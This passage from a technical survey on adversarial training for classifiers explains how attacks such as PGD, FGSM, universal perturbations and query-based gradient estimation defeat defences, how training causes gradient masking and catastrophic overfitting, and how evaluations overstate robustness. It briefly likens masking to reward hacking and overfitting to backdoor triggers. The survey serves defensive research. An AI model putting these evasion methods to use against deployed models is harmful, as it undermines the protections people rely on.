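| FGSM | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| Universal perturbation | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to look for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label, here the one to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. The retrained classifiers had learned the adversarial images about as well as the clean ones, but both attacks worked about as often as before when Thakur and colleagues reran them. They got the same 99% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

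The 99% figures are hard to interpret, though, because neither attack has a fixed ε. Both search for the smallest change that works, whatever its size, so they fool nearly any classifier, including robust ones. The size of the changes is a more useful measure for such attacks, but Thakur and colleagues report only the share of images fooled. Retraining may have made the classifier somewhat harder to attack without affecting that share. The result does show that 90.8% accuracy on known Carlini-Wagner images gave no protection against new ones.

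FGSM does have a fixed limit, and here retraining cut the share of attacks that fooled the classifier by about half. But FGSM takes only one step, and Thakur and colleagues attribute the drop to the attack's simplicity. Storing more images hardly helped. The re-attack fooled the classifier 47.8% of the time with 9,000 stored images and 44.7% with 50,000. All those images came from the same frozen model, so the extra ones mostly repeated what the classifier had already learned.

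The last row of the table appears to show fixed-set training succeeding against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. Thakur and colleagues made theirs with a method from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), which trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce the pattern. Training adds the pattern to images, passes them through the target classifier, and uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator so that more predictions come out wrong. The attacker can then run the generator without the classifier, but a true re-attack on a retrained classifier requires retraining the generator too.

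Thakur and colleagues never say that they retrained the generator against the retrained classifier, and their explanations suggest that they didn't. They call the attack "black-box", meaning that the attacker can't see inside the classifier. They also say that FGSM did better than the universal perturbation after retraining because it had the retrained classifier's gradients, which a retrained generator would also have had.

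They can't have reused the same adversarial test images in every run either. With 12,500 stored images, the classifier got 8.5% of clean images and 11.5% of adversarial ones wrong. If its predictions for the two versions of an image differ, at least one must be wrong, so at most 20% of predictions could have changed. But the reported share fooled is 24%. One possible explanation is that they used a new pattern from the old generator.

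*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) definitely recomputed its attack after training. It fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on images carrying patterns from a stored pool of ten, then computed a new pattern for the fine-tuned network. The share of images fooled fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and it was 80.0% after a second round with a new pool. Thakur and colleagues used different networks and attacks, but given these results, their drop to 13% would be surprising if they had recomputed the attack.

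Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining can easily defend neural networks, since real attackers seldom have continuous access to a model's gradients. But if the generator was the old one, the 13% supports a narrower claim, that retraining stops attackers who keep using a pattern designed for the previous model.

### A fixed set that did worse than no defence

So far, fixed-set training has at worst failed to help. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, which compared it with in-loop training and with no defence, it did a lot of harm. The task is to predict from a person's census data whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The attacker may change six numeric features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to ε standard deviations each, but may not touch categories such as occupation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners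 and the accuracy on low earners, so random guessing scores 50%. These are the results for logistic regression, a linear model, under fresh attacks:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5% | 73.1% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Fixed set | 69.6% | 55.0% | 40.4% | 29.6% |
| In-loop | 74.0% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

At ε = 0.3, the model trained on a fixed set scored more than 34 points below the undefended model and far below random guessing. At the same ε, a small neural network scored 62.8% with no defence, 4.5% when trained on a fixed set, and 74.2% when attacks were recomputed during training.

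This was a side experiment on a single dataset, and it is poorly documented. The researchers kept only averages for the fixed-set models and don't give the strength of the attack that produced the stored copies. They left out those models' fairness results because the files failed a consistency check, and they haven't released their code. The in-loop attack was also weaker than its nominal ε of 0.3. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1. If anything, this put in-loop training at a disadvantage, but it still performed better. Weak testing is unlikely to explain the logistic regression results, because gradient-sign attacks are very hard to improve on for a linear model.

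The reversed weight from the two-feature example may be one reason that training on stored adversarial examples can make a model easier to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) points out that an attacker can make a useful but fragile feature correlate with the wrong label, and that a feature with a negative correlation becomes useful once a model flips its sign. Both points apply to stored adversarial examples, so a model trained on them can learn to reverse its weight on the fragile feature.

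Suppose a feature averages η for high earners and −η for low earners, and the old attack shifted it by ε towards the wrong side. For high earners, its average over one clean record and *k* stored copies is

(η + k(η − ε)) / (k + 1) = η − ε · k / (k + 1)

With the ten copies used here, this average is negative for any feature whose η is less than 10/11 of ε. Such a feature points toward the wrong label across the training data as a whole, so a model that fits the data well will tend to give it a reversed weight. In the two-feature example, ten stored copies would lower the second feature's average from 0.2 to about −0.07. An attack on the new model pushes the feature further in the direction it already leans on clean data, so the natural signal and the attack both count against the right answer.

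Some of the results fit this account. Reversed weights should hurt on clean data, and the fixed-set logistic regression did lose seven points there. At ε = 0.3, the undefended logistic regression ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 76% of the time, and the fixed-set one did so 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a strong enough attack can push any vulnerable model below 50%, whatever the signs of its weights. The neural network's clean accuracy didn't fall, so on this account it would have had to treat clean and stored inputs differently. Checking the logistic regression's weights would be a simple test, but the researchers don't report them.

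### Examples made against only part of the system

Fixed sets have also been popular for defences that leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network, the cleaner, in front of it to try to remove the attacker's changes from the image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) took 30,000 ImageNet training images and ran seven attacks on each, using FGSM and a multi-step version of it against three networks. They stored the resulting 210,000 adversarial images and trained a cleaner on them, aiming to make the classifier's output on a cleaned image match its output on the original.

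This cleaner won a defence competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference by a large margin. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on generating transferable attacks, the cleaner resists existing transfer attacks and needs much less data and time than adversarial training. Liao and colleagues also reported good results against what they called white-box attacks. They acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the better word, because the attacks used the classifier's gradients without accounting for the cleaner.

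An attacker who knows about the cleaner can treat the cleaner and classifier as one network and compute gradients through both. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) did this with otherwise unmodified PGD. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could make the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that a cleaner can remove much of the robustness of the classifier behind it. A CIFAR-10 classifier that had gone through in-loop PGD training got 43.3% of images right under PGD with no cleaner, but only 7.9% behind Liao and colleagues' type of cleaner, and 27.4% and 13.7% behind two other types. Zhou and colleagues had trained the Liao-type cleaner with a different robust classifier, but accuracy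 under PGD was only 13.8% with that classifier too. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the problem.

Part of the problem is that the attacker can make the cleaner increase the damage to an image. In one comparison, attacked images differed from the originals by 7.5 units on average (adding up the differences over all pixels). After cleaning, the difference was 18.7 units, more than twice as large.

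Zhou and colleagues suspected that cleaners were weak against white-box attacks because of their training examples. Developers usually make these examples against the classifier alone, so they don't depend on the cleaner, and they never change because the classifier's weights are frozen. Zhou and colleagues retrained two types of cleaner with their original losses, using PGD examples made against the cleaner and classifier together. In white-box tests, both did clearly better than versions trained on examples made against the classifier alone.

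However, the comparison changes two things. The new examples target the whole system, and they are recomputed as the cleaner's weights change, which makes this in-loop training. Training a third group of cleaners on a stored set, generated against the whole system with an already trained cleaner in place, would have shown how much each change contributed. The arguments about outdated weights suggest that such a set would also become outdated, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

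Better examples didn't completely repair the cleaners either. Zhou and colleagues then developed a training method that also penalises the cleaner when the classifier gets the cleaned image wrong. The new method removed most of the harm, but in this test the classifier still scored slightly lower with the cleaner (41.7%) than without it (43.3%).

### Where a fixed set is good enough

The clearest advantage is that fixed-set training takes less computation. Suppose training makes 200 passes over the data, the attack is seven-step PGD, and one forward and backward pass for one image is one unit of work. Ordinary training then takes 200 units per image. In-loop training takes 1,600, because each training step also requires seven attack steps. Fixed-set training takes 407, with seven units to generate the attack once and 400 to train on the image and its stored adversarial copy. Training a model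 to attack adds to this total if the defender doesn't already have one.

The difference is much bigger for slow attacks. With an attack of 1,000 steps, the fixed set requires 1,400 units per image and in-loop training requires more than 200,000. This is one reason defenders store examples from optimisation-based attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, which would be impractical to rerun for every batch.

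Fixed-set training also tends to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Thakur and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed at about 92%, and the retrained medical classifier in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* went from 85.1% to 84.3%. In-loop training usually reduces it more. But fixed-set training may preserve clean accuracy partly because the model still relies on the same fragile features as before. In the setting that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, with a strong feature that is right 95% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, because it can only be that accurate by relying on the fragile features. Real images may not behave like this.

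A stored set works well when attackers reuse the same attack. If they share one universal pattern or repeatedly send the same altered files, the stored examples closely match the inputs the model will receive, and about 90% accuracy on them is a useful figure. The same is true of attacks that don't depend on the model, such as the rescaling attack on demand forecasts.

Training on a fixed set can also be enough against attackers who can't adapt. The NIPS competition was roughly such a setting, since the attacks that the cleaner resisted were not designed for it. Outside a competition, the defender has to be confident that attackers can't get the retrained model's weights or send it enough queries to find new errors by trial and error. Attackers may also use examples made on other models, and a fixed set helps against these only to the extent that its own examples resemble them.

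## When the attack used in training is too weak

In-loop training recomputes its adversarial examples from the current weights, so those weights also affect how well the attack works. The loss on attacked inputs can therefore fall either because harmful changes to the input have become rare or because the attack has become worse at finding them. When the attack takes only one gradient step, training often makes the attack worse.

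### Two ways to a low training loss

Tramèr and colleagues described both outcomes as minima of the same objective. Suppose the defender approximates the inner maximisation with FGSM and trains the model to lower the average of loss(w, x_FGSM, y). A flexible enough model can bring this average close to zero in two ways:

- The worst-case loss is also close to zero, so the model is truly robust.
- The worst-case loss is still large, but a single gradient step no longer finds the changes that cause it. Tramèr and colleagues call this the degenerate minimum.

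A small change can be enough to cause this failure, as a made-up example with a single input value shows. The attacker may move the value by up to 8 in either direction. FGSM moves it by the full 8 in whichever direction increases the loss at the starting point.

| Model | Loss at −8 | Loss at +8 | FGSM moves to | Loss in training | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2 | 2.0 | +8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
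| Robust | 0.1 | 0.2 | +8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Masked | 0.2 | 2.0 | −8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The masked model is the undefended one with a small dent in its loss surface around the original value. Inside the dent, the loss rises to the left, so FGSM moves the value to −8, where the loss was low even without the dent. The robust and masked models have the same training loss, so the defender can't use it to tell which one training has produced. But an attacker who first moves the value right by 2, out of the dent, and then follows the slope will reach +8.

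This is gradient masking caused by the training itself. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

### A masked network on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had trained an Inception v3 network, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with a one-step attack that pushed each image towards its least likely label. Tramèr and colleagues attacked that network in several ways, with ε at 16, and compared it with an undefended network of the same design. These are the error rates:

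| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One-step examples from an undefended Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The training attack raised the trained network's error by less than five points. Tramèr and colleagues next moved each pixel by 8 in a random direction and then by 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign. This attack computes one gradient and stays within the same limit, but the error rate more than doubled, to 64.8%. Two gradient steps did more damage than a random step followed by a gradient step on the undefended network, as expected, but less on the trained network, so following the gradient at the original image was a worse first step there than moving in a random direction.

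Examples transferred from the undefended Inception v4 also did more damage than the white-box one-step attack, which is another sign of masking.

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that their network failed against stronger attacks. It classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version, where an undefended network got 0.7%. They suspected that resisting iterative attacks might require much larger models. Tramèr and colleagues showed that even the resistance to one-step attacks was partly illusory.

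Tramèr and colleagues measured the masking directly with an approximation ratio, the loss that the one-step attack reaches divided by the highest possible loss. Nobody knows the highest possible loss, so they substituted the loss reached by an iterative attack. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the ratio was 19% for the undefended network and 7% for the trained one, so the one-step attack was a poor approximation even before training and a worse one afterward. They write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but they must mean the share reached, because they treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration.

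The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's, at 0.17 against 0.10, so the explanation isn't a flat loss surface, where small gradients would give an attacker little to follow. The gradients pointed in directions less useful to an attacker. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

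One-step examples generated from the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They fooled the undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples from the undefended Inception v3. If the network had only learned to withstand a strong attack, its examples should have remained effective against other networks.

### Label leaking

A one-step attack can also reveal the true label to the network. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples were much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label. Because a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, and defined an example as leaking its label if the network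 classifies it correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not.

The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or a one-step attack that didn't need the true label. The attack they used to train their main network also didn't need the true label, because it aimed at the least likely one. Tramèr and colleagues later found that this network was masked, so keeping the true label out of the attack doesn't prevent masking.

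Mądry and colleagues found that their FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD at large ε and also did poorly on clean images. They attributed this failure to label leaking. At smaller ε, they found that the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to produce similar examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train with. As a single step gets longer, the slope at its start becomes a less accurate guide to the loss at its end.

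### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020 most researchers had dismissed FGSM training as ineffective. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it often works well for a while, but then accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a couple of passes over the data, even on the training images. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It is much more sudden than robust overfitting.

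They also found that FGSM training can work if each attack starts at a random point in the perturbation set. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
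| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, so Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data and stopped training if accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped.

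According to Wong and colleagues, a random start helps because it makes the training perturbations more varied. Without it, FGSM starts from the original image and changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. When they ran PGD against a collapsed network, the perturbations it found tended to lie between zero and ε, a range that training had not covered.

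*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A quick calculation shows the size of the effect. Take a pixel with a positive gradient sign, a start drawn evenly from −ε to ε, and a step of ε. Half the time the step goes past ε and the attack clips it back. Otherwise the pixel ends up between 0 and ε. The root-mean-square change is

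√(½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓) · ε ≈ 0.82ε

instead of ε. With a step of 2ε, every pixel ends up on the boundary again, so the perturbation is back to its full length. It has also lost its variety, so the collapse at a step of 16 fits both explanations.

A random start only partly fixes the problem. At ε = 16, the 2020 paper reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD for FGSM training with a random start, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass over the data to the 70th.

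The collapse is reversible if the defender acts quickly. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trains a network with FGSM without a random start, but switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins. The network loses and regains its robustness several times and ends up robust. The paper concludes that FGSM training succeeds when it can recover from the collapse, and that the random start matters because it helps with recovery.

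N-FGSM, a popular successor, adds more noise without extra computation. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as usually drawing its starting point from −2ε to 2ε, taking a step of ε, and skipping the clipping. The same calculation gives a root-mean-square change of about 1.5ε, which is longer than plain FGSM's. Since N-FGSM prevents the collapse at moderate ε, shorter perturbations can't be the whole explanation. It still collapses when ε is large.

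### Explanations and fixes from 2026

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to fixed step sizes. They took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at ε = 8 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at a step of 6 but dropped sharply at a step of 2. The network had fitted particular points along the attack direction but remained vulnerable between them. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2016 and drew a random ε for each image. Their network still developed gradient masking, so choosing a different size for each image isn't enough.

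Teymourian and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes almost no extra computation to check. One-step training already computes a gradient at the starting point to make the attack, then runs a backward pass at the attacked image to update the weights. Extending that backward pass to the pixels gives a second gradient. If the loss surface is nearly linear, the two gradients are similar. In one run, their alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

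Their training method, SORA, uses a related comparison to choose the step size for the next batch:

step = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. The moving average v equals 1 when the gradient stays the same between the two points, and it falls as the gradient changes more. On the 0 to 255 scale, v = 0.5 gives a maximum step of about 10, and v = 0 gives about 5. Each pixel then gets its own random step between zero and that maximum.

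SORA's biggest advantage is on unfamiliar data. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Replacing its adaptive step with a fixed one cut its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the largest allowed step, so adapting the step can't have made much difference there. This suggests that methods tuned on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets because CIFAR-10 is an easy case.

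*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead of the attack. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two of these saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by between 69% and 77%.

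So almost nothing in training moves the weights back. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' description of two minima with similar training losses, and also shows that no barrier separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones. The running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the collapse, so Pan resets the weights to that average if accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best.

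Pan added this rule to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none did with it. With the rule, the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as multi-step PGD training with weight averaging (50.49%). The final accuracy can depend heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, it was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated.

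The evidence for the fix is still limited. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run that collapsed without the rule, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the rule would not have detected the collapse.

There is also a gap in Pan's explanation that the drift comes from random noise in training, which averaging should cancel out. In plain FGSM training, where Pan made the detailed measurements, the drift has a consistent direction, so the average eventually follows it and resetting the weights doesn't work.

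Label leaking might supply that direction. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that the perturbation comes to carry the label and eventually dominates the network's prediction. To test this, the researchers gave each image a random label and computed the attack for that label. A network that reads the label from the perturbation should then predict the random label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer.

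Pan didn't find the lower training loss after the collapse that one might expect if networks gain from reading the label this way. However, Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which penalises very confident answers and could have hidden the gain. Pan's account is the best available explanation of why training doesn't recover by itself, but what starts the drift is still unsettled.

### Training on an upper bound as well

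An attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, and the degenerate minimum exists because training can make the underestimate worse. De Palma and colleagues added a term that errs in the other direction. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values that each pixel may have and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. This gives a loss that the true worst case can't exceed. One version of their training loss is

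(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · upper bound on the loss

where α sets the balance. Misleading gradients do nothing to lower the upper bound, so masking no longer offers an easy way out. On CIFAR-10, the added term prevented the collapse of FGSM training at ε = 8 and even at ε = 24. Combined with N-FGSM at ε = 24, it gave more robust networks than five-step PGD training, in less time.

The bound is loose, especially in deep networks, and pushing it down too hard lowers accuracy under attack. Computing it takes about two extra forward passes per batch. De Palma and colleagues also offer a substitute that takes only one.

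### Whether a stronger attack solves the problem

The obvious fix is to train with PGD and accept the extra computation. Seven-step PGD needs eight forward and backward passes per batch, compared with two for FGSM. Wong and colleagues measured about the same fourfold difference in training time on CIFAR-10, with 105 seconds per epoch for PGD and 25 for FGSM. But PGD needed fewer epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, so total training time was 17.5 minutes, compared with 6.3 for FGSM.

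*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings, with three runs of each. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD with weight averaging reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. The best one-step methods reached about 50% in 2,600 to 2,900 seconds, and N-FGSM reached 47.8% in 1,941 seconds. The stronger attack's extra half point of accuracy over the best one-step methods doesn't seem worth the added time.

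The main benefit of multi-step training is reliability. NuAT had the highest AutoAttack score of the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 (50.1%), but it scored 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training scored 26.9%. LIET, another one-step method, did well on both datasets, scoring 50.0% and 26.6%. A defender with new data can't know in advance whether a one-step method will work on it, and has to check with a stronger attack anyway.

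No fixed number of steps is enough in every case. Seven worked for Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% under seven-step PGD, about four points more than under twenty steps. The gap shows that the training attack missed some harmful changes, but accuracy stayed far above zero. At ε = 24, De Palma and colleagues' one-step method did better than training with five steps. Larger perturbation sets probably need more steps, because the loss surface can curve more within them.

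Very short attacks can also mislead a defender who uses them to check robustness. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Each of the three steps had a size of 2, so the attack could move at most 6 units from any starting point, although the limit was 8.

Even a 50-step PGD test can overestimate robustness. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, the one-step method ELLE averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With three runs, the AutoAttack figures would fit two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. By the same arithmetic, the weakest network would still have scored around 37% under 50-step PGD.

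In a network without gradient masking, the gradients before and after the attack step should agree, and additional gradient steps should do more damage than a random one. Tramèr and colleagues found that additional gradient steps again did more damage than a random one when they trained partly on examples generated from other networks. The trained network's weights can't affect the strength of those examples. The approximation ratio also recovered, from 7% to 13% or 18% depending on the mix. However, these networks still had little resistance to white-box iterative attacks, so an absence of masking doesn't make a network robust.

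Robustness can be proved only for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with ε at 0.3 and used an exact solver to check every change up to 0.1. The FGSM-trained network scored 97.5% under PGD at that limit, and the solver proved that it classified 96.8% of images correctly under every change within the limit. Masking could therefore have inflated the PGD score by less than one point. At the full ε of 0.3, the check was too slow to finish even on these small networks.

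## Attacks borrowed from other models or refreshed in rounds

A defender can attack the current model at every update, attack an old model once, or choose something in between. These options differ in which model the attack runs against and how often the defender reruns it.

| Attack runs against | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | At every update | PGD training |
| An old model | Once | Training on a stored set |
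| A frozen model | For every batch | The private copy of Magika |
| The current model or one of several frozen ones | For every batch | Ensemble adversarial training |
| The latest finished model | Once per round | The Go experiments below |

Rerunning an attack against a frozen model adds some variety, for instance through PGD's random starts, but it can't find weaknesses that training has since introduced. Attacking the latest model once per round finds them, although the examples start to go out of date with the next update.

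Refreshing a stored set occasionally doesn't add much computation. In the earlier case of 200 passes over the data and seven-step PGD, a fixed set took 407 units of work per image and in-loop training took 1,600. Regenerating the set every ten passes would take 540. Developers of language models can refresh a pool of attack prompts in the same way. How well this works depends on how much the model changes between refreshes and on what the defender does with the old examples.

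### Ensemble adversarial training

One-step training can fail because the attack's strength depends on the model's own weights, so training can weaken the attack instead of making the model robust. To avoid this, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the attacks on other models, a method they named ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, they randomly picked either the model being trained or one of two or three frozen ImageNet classifiers. They ran a one-step attack against the chosen model, replaced half the batch with the attacked images, and updated the model being trained.

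That model can still learn to misdirect the attack computed against it, but this does not weaken the examples made with the frozen classifiers. The loss on those examples stays high until the model classifies them correctly.

Part of this procedure amounts to fixed-set training. A frozen classifier's gradient for a given image never changes, so a developer could compute all the borrowed attacks in advance. With two frozen classifiers, only about one batch in three would then need a fresh attack gradient. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the gradients could be precomputed, but computed them during training. They had to use smaller batches to fit all the models in memory, and an Inception v3 network needed 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' version.

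For the test, they took three ordinary classifiers that had played no part in training. They ran five kinds of attack against each one and against all three together, then tried the resulting images on the defended networks. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of these 20 transfer attacks, with ε at 16:

| Network | Training | Clean | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
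|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
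| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on attacks borrowed from other models cut Inception ResNet v2's worst transfer error from 34.5% to 27.0%. The network got 20.2% of clean images wrong, so the worst transfer attack added only about seven points to its error.

Adding a third frozen model lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error by only 0.6 points and raised its error under the one-step white-box attack by 13 points, presumably because only a quarter of the batches now contained attacks on the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from using attacks that the model being trained can't weaken, and that a greater variety of attacks adds little.

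The ensemble-trained networks were still vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks. They did about as badly as the Inception v3 trained only on its own one-step examples, both under iterative attacks and under the attack that takes a random step before its gradient step.

### One network, two verdicts

In 2017, this method won the opening round of a contest and also drew a flat rejection. The contest was the NIPS competition on adversarial examples, where attackers submitted programs that altered images within a fixed limit, without seeing the defences' weights or sending them queries. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in that round. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks, and the runner-up averaged 89.9%. (The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network got 97.9% of the clean ones right.)

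Mądry and colleagues wrote that training on attacks from similar networks is not an effective defence in the white-box setting, because PGD can reliably produce adversarial examples for the resulting networks.

Both judgements are correct, because they assume different threat models. PGD defeats the network when the attacker can use the network's gradients. An attacker without the weights has to craft perturbations on another model and hope they transfer, and iterative attacks such as PGD transfer less well than FGSM. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, FGSM was the most damaging transfer attack.

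"Transfer attack" covers a wide range of strengths, though. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of clean images right. These are its results under seven-step PGD, depending on where the attacker computed the examples:

| Examples computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| A separate PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 50.0% |

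An attacker does far more damage with a copy trained the same way as the target than with an ordinary network. The three test classifiers in the ensemble experiments were all ordinary, so the 27.0% result might be worse against a well-prepared attacker. Tramèr and colleagues tested examples from one ensemble-trained Inception v3 on another and found no vulnerability. But the source network was weak against iterative attacks, so it may not represent a properly robust copy well.

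They also proved that if the trained model resists the borrowed attacks, its error under a new transfer attack is bounded, provided that the new attack isn't "much stronger" on average than the borrowed ones. A defender can't check that condition for attacks that don't exist yet.

The contest also shows how easily a network can move from one threat model to another. After the opening round, Tramèr and colleagues published their network's weights, so other teams could run white-box attacks on it, and most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner, Liao and colleagues' cleaner, again averaged 95.3% accuracy, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another team randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every submitted attack. Some of those attacks used the published weights but targeted the network without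 the random perturbation, so they weren't full white-box tests of that entry.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't rule out gradient attacks either. If a service returns the model's confidence in each label, an attacker can estimate the gradient by querying it with many slightly changed copies of an image and comparing the confidences. Tramèr and colleagues warned that this would allow their random-step attack, to which the ensemble-trained networks are vulnerable. Returning only the label prevents this way of estimating the gradient.

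### What happens when the defender discards old examples

A defender who attacks the latest model once per round has to decide whether to keep the examples from earlier rounds. Discarding them can undo the defence. In the two-feature example from earlier, the clean inputs are y(1, 0.2) and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. Suppose the defender trains each new model on the clean data and the newest attack only:

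| Round | Training data | Weights that fit it | Where a fresh attack goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean | (1, 10) | y(0.7, −0.1) |
| 1 | Clean and y(0.7, −0.1) | (1, −4) | y(0.7, 0.5) |
| 2 | Clean and y(0.7, 0.5) | (1, 10) | y(0.7, −0.1) |

Round 2 produces the original undefended model again, and the cycle can repeat forever. Every model in the cycle classifies its training data perfectly but misclassifies every freshly attacked input.

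Keeping both attacked points ends the cycle. With the first weight fixed at 1 and the second written as *b*, each point has a positive margin under these conditions:

- y(0.7, −0.1) requires 0.7 − 0.1b > 0, so b < 7
- y(0.7, 0.5) requires 0.7 + 0.5b > 0, so b > −1.4

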